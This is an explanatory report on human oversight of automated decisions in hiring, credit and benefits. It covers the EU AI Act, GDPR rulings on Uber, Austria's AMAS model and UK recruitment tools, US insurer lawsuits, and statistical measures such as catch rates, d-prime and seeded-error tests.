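The draft may not change much before publication. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards. If a draft passes the public enquiry vote, they can publish it without the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. A union that objected in September to a weak clause on overload might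 therefore have to wait for the second edition. The Commission also reviews each standard against the Act before citing it.

### Forced errors in the Spanish guideline

Spain's agency for supervising AI has published a guideline on human oversight that came out of a Spanish pilot project and is not legally binding (AESIA, 2025). To counter automation bias, the guideline recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice them.

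One of its examples, close to the benefits office, is a system that proposes how much aid to award a family. In forced-error mode, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the correct range. The deployer runs such tests before the system goes live and as part of staff training. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because an error planted in live use could lead to a real error.

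The forced-error mode would provide direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. But it would show how they perform in a test, probably when they know they are being tested. An official who catches eight out of ten planted errors on a quiet training day may catch far fewer with 40 files due by Friday. AESIA sets no pass mark, and its list of suggested documents includes manuals that describe the mode but no record of how staff performed.

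AESIA also advises logging both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person took. Both entries are needed to work out how often reviewers changed an outcome. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action before the system takes it, and it is wary of systems that act first and let a person reverse the result. In the aid example, the official examines applications one by one. The guideline gives no figure for how many applications one official can handle, so an office could adopt AESIA's preferred design and still give one official 10,000 applications a year.

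### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Once the supermarket chain buys the tool, it has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must follow the instructions for use, ensure the quality of input data, monitor how the system operates, and inform others and suspend use if a risk arises. As an employer, the chain must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

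"Necessary support" could cover a great deal. A recruiter who has 20 seconds per CV arguably lacks it, but Article 26 mentions neither time nor targets, and the deployer doesn't have to formally assess its own arrangements before it starts using the system. The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

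### What the fundamental rights impact assessment adds

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A benefits office and a bank with a credit-scoring system therefore have to carry out the assessment. A supermarket chain that uses AI in hiring does not, although a rejected job applicant may lose as much as a rejected borrower.

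The deployer must describe how it will use the system, including for how long and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

Article 27 requires the deployer to describe its own plan for oversight. A bank could state that two loan officers will review 50 refusals a day and that each can open the applicant's bank statements, and an inspector could later compare this with the staff rota. But the bank could also write only that "trained staff will oversee the system", because Article 27 does not specify how detailed the description must be. The Omnibus allows deployers to reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, and instructs the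 AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, to produce a questionnaire template. If the template includes a question about the number of cases per reviewer, it could improve human control more than Article 27 does.

### A sound design in a bad workplace

Suppose the software company tests its tool with 20 recruiters who have five minutes per CV. The recruiters catch 60 of 100 planted errors, and the company records this in its technical documentation. The supermarket chain then gives its own recruiters 30 seconds per CV and a bonus for filling vacancies quickly. The recorded result is still accurate, but it is now weak evidence of how well the recruiters' checks protect the supermarket's applicants from errors. Cutting the time per CV would not trigger a new conformity assessment, which is required when the system itself is substantially modified.

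The table applies this division to the six parts of a decision right. The provider's assessment can cover the items in the middle column, while the deployer controls those in the right-hand column.

| Part of the decision right | Provider, before sale | Deployer, during use |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the software allow the recruiter to depart from the ranking? | Do the company's rules allow it? |
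| Information | Do the screen and instructions help her interpret a score? | Can she see the full application and ask for more? |
| Time | Do the instructions state how long a proper review takes? | How many CVs must she review each day? |
| Competence | Does the training material cover the tool's known errors? | Who gets the job, and do they complete the training? |
| Freedom from penalty | Is overriding as quick as accepting? | What do targets and managers reward? |
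| Power to change the outcome | Does the override function work? | Does the candidate she rescues get an interview? |

Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion from psychological research. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other suspected causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, among the requirements for providers. They argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias to the extent that they control its causes. They consider this reading plausible, but courts are not bound by it.

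### Why the duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The wording of Article 14 adds to the difficulty because it requires only that people be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. The company could then consider its duty met if the recruitment tool displayed "Remember that AI can make mistakes" every morning. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 demands effective oversight, so the measures should reduce the bias.

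Even on their stricter reading, an authority would struggle to prove a breach because awareness is a state of mind. The authority could try to infer a lack of awareness from biased decisions, but one bad decision is weak evidence, since a recruiter may reject a good candidate for many reasons. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for most cases.

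The authority would also need to know what the right decision was, which is often disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a tool whose provider applies a four-fifths threshold. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the recruiter accepts the list, it is unclear whether she has shown automation bias or made a defensible decision.

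Testing with deliberate errors avoids part of this problem because the tester chooses cases with a clear answer. AESIA's aid official either notices that the amount doesn't fit the family's income or doesn't. But such a test can't settle disputed cases, and a result from a test environment doesn't prove what happened to a particular applicant.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable proof for now. A psychologist could examine what the provider told reviewers about automation bias and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions. If a recruiter approved 400 rankings in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each, and an expert could explain what a person can check in that time. They also propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement develops with the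 evidence. Testing each oversight arrangement would be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

If providers can be faulted only when recruiters rely too much on the system's rankings, they may fill the screen with warnings that make recruiters distrust good rankings as well as bad ones. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the applicants.

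### Can authorities reach the workplace?

Defenders of the Act can reply that its checks continue after the sale. The provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its life. If the recruitment tool logs its rankings and the recruiters' final choices, the provider could notice that recruiters at one customer never depart from the ranking. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the conformity assessment at least covers what the provider intends to monitor. The Omnibus dropped a binding template for these plans, and the Commission must instead publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

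Market surveillance authorities can go further, because they have legal powers to demand documents and inspect premises. Under the revised Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating the supermarket chain could get the tool's logs this way.

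The reply is right about the law, but these channels will reveal less on their own than it suggests. A provider sees only what its software records, which doesn't include a manager's spoken instruction to follow the ranking. It also has little commercial reason to report a customer for careless review. Article 77 covers documentation that an organisation creates or maintains under the AI Act, and a sales target or bonus scheme may not qualify. An inspector can ask about both, but she needs a reason to visit this company and a standard for judging what she finds. The Act sets no figure for an acceptable workload or catch rate.

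Responsibility for enforcement can also be divided. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the AI Office supervises the company as the provider, while a national authority supervises a supermarket chain that uses the tool. The AI Office would then hold the evidence about the interface and the national authority the evidence about the workload, and they would have to combine the two to explain why recruiters miss errors. The Omnibus requires the authorities to cooperate and allows a national authority to ask the AI Office to assess a provider.

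### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III. The Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, fixed new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |
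| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to assess themselves without a cited standard on human oversight.

The Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers a type and model of system, regardless of when each customer buys it. If the software company lawfully sells its recruitment tool to one employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without a conformity assessment. Because the exemption extends to all operators, including deployers, an employer that uses the tool would not owe the duties in Article 26 either. A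 public benefits office and its provider have until August 2030 to comply.

The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply in the meantime, and the AI Act will not displace them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision could still count as solely automated under Article 22 even if the provider and the deployer had met all their oversight duties under the Act.

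## What have regulators and courts found when they looked at human review?

European regulators and courts have so far ruled on human review mostly under data protection law, because the AI Act's duties for recruitment, credit and benefits systems do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, patients have sued health insurers, relying partly on the terms of their health plans. In most of these disputes, an organisation claimed that people made the decisions, and a regulator, court or opposing party then asked for evidence.

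### Low-scoring candidates in UK recruitment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its findings on automated hiring tools in *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. More than 30 employers had spoken to the ICO voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Their tools typically analysed written applications or skills tests and scored each candidate for suitability or "fit". The employers generally said that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and chose who went forward.

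In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied.

An ICO case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. The same process can therefore produce solely automated rejections alongside acceptances that involve a manager's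 judgement.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 150 green, 250 amber and 600 red. At three minutes each, reading every application takes 50 hours, while reading only the green ones takes seven and a half. If the manager reads the green candidates' answers and turns down 90 of them, she has exercised judgement, and her record might impress an auditor. But the auditor could learn nothing from it about the 600 people marked red, whose answers she never read.

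The ICO said employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the tool makes some decisions and provide the legal safeguards, such as the chance to obtain human intervention. The second option may attract many employers, because reading all 1,000 applications would take up much of the time the tool saves. The ICO also said employers cannot count helping to configure a scoring model as involvement in later decisions about individual candidates.

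After the exercise, the ICO set out expectations for employers but issued no fines. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) interprets these expectations as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. Because the employers were volunteers, the findings can't show how common it is across the economy to reject applications that no one has read. The ICO does cite a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, 37 percent of whom automated rejections entirely.

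### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. Several drivers asked for the data and reasoning behind these decisions. Uber replied that employees on its risk team had made them, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions did not apply. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

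The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber in April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act. Missing evidence counted against Uber, which, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, gave no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the risk team had decided after talking to them.

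The court ordered Uber to disclose information to drivers, but did not decide whether any driver had committed fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests for information, while the court did not find this sufficiently shown for a fourth. According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola appeal sought information about how journeys were allocated, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court again treated several of the automated processes as automated decisions, and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision. In a further ruling in October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the disclosure order.

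### The largest fine concerned decisions without a human

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber says that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, as Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*.

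The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the Uber case, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because human intervention was completely absent. It lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. It does not list permanent deactivation for fraud, where Uber had claimed in Amsterdam that its risk team made the decision. The authority that issued the fine therefore did not have to decide how good a human review must be, although commentators have read the fine as a warning against rubber-stamping.

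Two other recent cases also involved decisions made without a human. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes how the supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human took part. It barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. It accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining it poorly. The same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards.

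No fine published by early December 2026 appears to rest mainly on a finding that a reviewer was present but exercised no judgement. The Amsterdam appeal judgment comes closest to such a finding, and it ordered disclosure.

### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

Austria's public employment service wanted all its advisers to use a statistical model called AMAS from January 2021. The model estimated a job seeker's chances of finding work from data such as age group, gender, education and health impairments, and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group had access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

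The service said that advisers would make the final assessment after talking to the job seeker. The Datenschutzbehörde banned the system in August 2020, before the national launch. It argued that the service's internal guidelines were not binding, and that advisers with shortened consultations might routinely adopt the calculated value. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The court relied on the guidelines and training, and treated whether advisers would follow them as a separate question from whether the system was lawful.

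Austria's highest administrative court rejected that reasoning in December 2023. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) applied the SCHUFA judgment, issued two weeks earlier, and held that the calculation itself can be an automated decision even if an adviser has the final say. The test is whether the calculated value largely determines the group. Training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the value, but the value could still be decisive. The lower court had made no concrete findings on what other factors advisers would consider and how much weight those factors would carry, so the court sent the case back for a new decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated this test in June 2026, in a dispute over a credit score.

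In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service, this time on fuller evidence. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, could see an explanation of the classification and could ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the calculated value. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored changes so that they could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the value. The court found "no indications" that advisers would nevertheless treat the system as decisive.

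These safeguards cover several parts of a decision right, including authority, information and the power to change the outcome. They are also stronger than those in the Polish job centres, where managers sometimes prohibited overrides. But they mostly show how the service designed the process. PPC Land's account gives no figures on how often advisers in the pilot, which began in late 2018, departed from the value, or whether they were right to. A monitoring system could have recorded how often they did. The service deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 because of the ban, so by 2025 it may have been too late to get that figure.

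The court annulled the ban, but the ruling had little practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the deletion destroyed almost all of a roughly €2.5 million investment and the service will not revive the project. Job seekers gained little certainty either, because no court examined how advisers used the system across the country.

### Claim denials by US health insurers

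Two American health care lawsuits also concern whether the human review was real. Neither court has decided this yet, so the descriptions of what went wrong remain allegations.

The first concerns PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which the insurer Cigna uses to check whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors are supposed to review the resulting denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits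 law.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. But he accepted that three of the six plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna had submitted a sworn statement on this point from one of its medical staff.

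Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, states that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It also records an agreement to coordinate with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut so that Cigna's witnesses testify under oath only once for both cases.

The second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five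 hours, so applying the goal to each patient would leave almost no room for judgement. If staff only had to meet the goal on average, they could depart from the prediction for one patient as long as other patients' stays offset the difference.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary says the tool is a guide for providers and families and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts.

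The plaintiffs have since won access to evidence that regulators seldom see. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge at least partly granted their document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

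### The evidence that mattered, and who had to produce it

The disputes differ most in what happened when evidence was missing.

| Dispute | Most important evidence | Effect of missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK recruitment, 2026 | Managers' treatment of low-scoring candidates | Counted against the employers |
| Uber appeal, 2023 | No examples or numbers of conversations with drivers | Counted against Uber |
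| Austrian employment service, 2025 | Interviews, training, software safeguards and monitoring rules | Did not prevent a ruling for the service |
| KSV1870, 2025 | A rejection within about a minute and a reconstructed workflow | Mattered little, because the authority found no human involved |
| Cigna and UnitedHealth, pending | Internal documents, targets and sworn testimony | Will probably count against the patients |

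Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the basic rules on processing personal data. The Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly, since only Uber could know how often its staff had talked to drivers. The Austrian court's finding of "no indications" of over-reliance comes close to the opposite approach, because it leaves anyone who doubts the human review to show that advisers deferred to the system. The service had presented a good deal of evidence, and its system had never run nationally, so the court may have had little other evidence to consider. If the same reasoning were applied to a system in daily use, an organisation would benefit from not measuring what its reviewers do.

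The accountability principle has limits even in Europe. An authority that imposes a fine must establish the breach, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act will be presumed to comply. In the American lawsuits, the patients must prove their claims, but they can compel the insurers to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

An extremely short time per case is persuasive evidence that no real review took place. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though an insurer could argue that a doctor need not open the file if the billing codes plainly don't match. Four minutes would prove much less, because it is long enough for either a real review or a careless one. Batch approvals show that nobody considered each case separately at the moment of signing, but a reviewer might have read the files beforehand. Targets are harder to dispute as evidence.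 If UnitedHealth's documents confirm the 1 percent goal, they would show what the company wanted from its staff, regardless of what its manuals allowed.

Some of these cases began partly because people were not given proper reasons. Uber's drivers went to court because the company would not explain its decisions, and the Hamburg fine was for boilerplate answers. No court or regulator discussed here based its decision on a measured catch rate.

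### Powers and maximum penalties

Data protection authorities can demand information, enter premises, order changes and ban a use of data, as the Austrian authority did. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO power to require people to attend interviews, which could help it learn what managers tell staff in private. Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act can restrict a product or have it withdrawn.

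| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine for breaching the rules on human involvement | Can the affected person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | National data protection authority | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, including for compensation |
| UK GDPR | ICO | £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, including for compensation |
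| AI Act | Market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | No, but she can complain to the authority |
| Colorado's Act | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer-protection law | No |

For a supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €80 million under the GDPR and €60 million under the AI Act. A Colorado lender that gave 150 refused applicants a sham review could face up to $3 million in penalties if each review counted as a violation, but until 2030 it would usually have 60 days to fix the problem first.

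Public bodies may face no fine, because the GDPR and the AI Act both let each member state decide whether to fine its own authorities. For a benefits office, a ban like the one the Austrian employment service faced could matter more than a fine.

### Why cases are rare

People affected by a decision usually can't see how it was reviewed. A candidate rated red gets the same rejection letter whether the manager read her answers for ten minutes or not at all. In the Cigna case, three plaintiffs lost claims over whether PxDx had handled their bills, which Cigna was much better placed to know than they were. Uber's drivers needed a lawsuit and an appeal to establish their right to information that might support a further complaint.

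Many cases start with complaints, so the outcome depends on whether someone organises them. The Uber fine came six years after a French human rights group filed a collective complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The privacy organisation noyb represented the complainant against KSV1870. Someone who suspects that their loan application received only a perfunctory review rarely has such support. New York City's reliance on complaints also had poor results. The ICO went to employers without waiting for a rejected candidate to complain, but employers with the weakest review had good reason not to volunteer.

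Courts may also have to examine each decision separately. In February 2025, the Munich appeal court (OLG München) considered a request to stop a credit agency from scoring someone automatically. It reasoned in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025) that Article 22 gives no general right to such an order, because whether a decision depends largely on a score must be checked in each case. A borrower who proves that one bank followed her score blindly may have to prove the same about the next bank.

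Even where people can sue, lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain. The Cigna plaintiffs filed in July 2023 and were still collecting evidence three years later. Applicants in Colorado have to rely on the attorney general, who is unlikely to learn of a sham review unless one of them complains.

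## How can human control over decisions be measured?

An organisation that wants to know its catch rate must first find out which outputs were wrong. Counting overrides is much easier because the software can log them, so most organisations are likely to start there.

### The override rate and the catch rate

Suppose the caseworker overrides 300 of the benefits system's 10,000 recommendations, 500 of which are wrong:

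override rate = outputs changed or rejected ÷ all outputs = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3 percent

If 240 of her overrides correct an error and the other 60 reject a good recommendation, two more figures follow:

catch rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs = 240 ÷ 500 = 48 percent

false override rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs = 60 ÷ 9,500 = 0.63 percent

A second office uses the same system, and its caseworker also overrides 300 recommendations but picks them at random. Since 5 percent of all recommendations are wrong, only about 15 of the overridden ones are wrong.

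| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors caught | 240 of 500 | 15 of 500 |
| Catch rate | 48% | 3% |
| Good recommendations rejected | 60 of 9,500 | 285 of 9,500 |
| False override rate | 0.63% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 320 | 770 |

The last row assumes that every decision is either to pay or to refuse, so rejecting a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision. Review removes 180 wrong decisions at the first office and adds 270 at the second. An auditor who has only the override rate cannot tell the two offices apart.

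The override rate is most informative when it is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is right if the operator has seen 10,000 files with 500 errors, but it can be unfair to someone who has seen far fewer. If a system errs in 0.5 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer of 100 files has a 61 percent chance of finding nothing to override.

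The paper also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate. But a caseworker who overrode 500 of 10,000 files at random would match the system's 5 percent error rate and catch only about 25 of its 500 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. Frequent overrides may also mean that the office should not be using the system.

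### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to say so

The caseworker might miss errors because she can't recognise them, or because she needs to be nearly certain before she overrides. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Psychologists use it to study people who look for something rare among many ordinary cases, such as airport security officers checking X-ray images for weapons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

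The theory assumes that each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct recommendations look odd. She overrides a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold. This produces four possible outcomes, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport screening: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. At the benefits office, these correspond to an error caught, an error accepted, a correct recommendation overridden and a correct recommendation accepted.

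Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct recommendations arouse, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold. The formulas are

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(50 percent) is 0 and z(3 percent) is −1.88.

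At the first office, d′ is −0.05 − (−2.49), or about 2.4. At the second office, it is −1.88 − (−1.88), or 0, so the caseworker there cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The values of c are about 1.3 and 1.9, both well above zero, so both caseworkers are reluctant to override.

A low d′ suggests that a reviewer needs better evidence, more time or more training. A high c could come from a slow override procedure or a manager who dislikes disagreement. Suppose the first office removes such a deterrent, and its caseworker becomes more willing to override but no better at spotting errors. If her false override rate rises to 5 percent, the theory predicts that she will catch about 79 percent of errors. She would catch 394 errors instead of 240, but reject 475 good recommendations instead of 60, so the office's wrong decisions for the year would rise from 320 to 581. That would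 be an improvement only if a missed error did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false override. This might be true if most missed errors deprived families of money they needed, while most false overrides paid people slightly too much.

So no single value of c is right for every office. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the decision to accept or reject AI advice in the same way. A general tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt them when the person is more accurate.

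The criterion can also move while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI support, some saw recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, and so made a different mix of errors. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. In a fraud investigation, a similar shift would mean more accusations on weaker evidence, which an accuracy figure would not reveal. The participants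 were members of the public solving 20 word puzzles, so the experiment gives no estimate of how far investigators would shift.

d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who makes no false overrides, because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 percent. To avoid this, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 errors and wrongly rejects none of 40 good recommendations, her corrected d′ is about 2.5. If she had wrongly rejected none of 400, it would be about 3.3. Auditors should therefore report the counts as well as d′.

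### Finding out which outputs were wrong

Of these figures, only the override rate can be calculated without knowing the right answers. The most direct way to establish these is to have experts decide a random sample of files again from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the caseworker's decision.

At the first office, the experts could recheck all 300 overrides and 500 of the 9,700 recommendations that the caseworker accepted. They would find about 13 errors among the 500. Allowing for chance, this suggests roughly 150 to 430 missed errors in the whole year and a catch rate between 36 and 62 percent. At ten minutes a file, rechecking these 800 files would take 133 hours. The estimate is imprecise because errors are rare among accepted files, and it would be even less precise if the system were more accurate.

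Experts may also disagree. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some legal aims have no clear right answer, since fairness has several definitions that an organisation cannot satisfy all at once. An office could have two experts decide each file independently and report how often they differ. If they differ on a tenth of the files, a catch rate based on one expert's opinion partly measures how often the caseworker agrees with that expert.

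Whether a decision was right sometimes depends on what happens later. A lender can see whether the people it approved repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A lender that calculated its catch rate from repayment records alone would leave out every applicant it refused who would have repaid.

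### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test avoids much of this work. Like Spain's forced-error mode, it uses planted errors, but the office mixes them into the caseworker's ordinary files and counts how many she catches. She needs about ten hours to review sixty planted errors.

The table shows how much an office can conclude from tests of different sizes. The middle column gives the 95 percent interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result.

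| Errors planted | If reviewers catch half | If reviewers catch none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | Below about 26% |
| 60 | 38% to 62% | Below about 5% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | Below about 1.5% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | Below about 0.8% |

A test with 60 errors can show that review is failing badly. If reviewers typically caught 5 percent of errors, they would miss all 60 less than one time in twenty. But 60 errors are too few to measure modest progress. To detect an improvement in the catch rate from 50 to 60 percent with reasonable confidence, the office would need nearly 400 errors in each of two tests.

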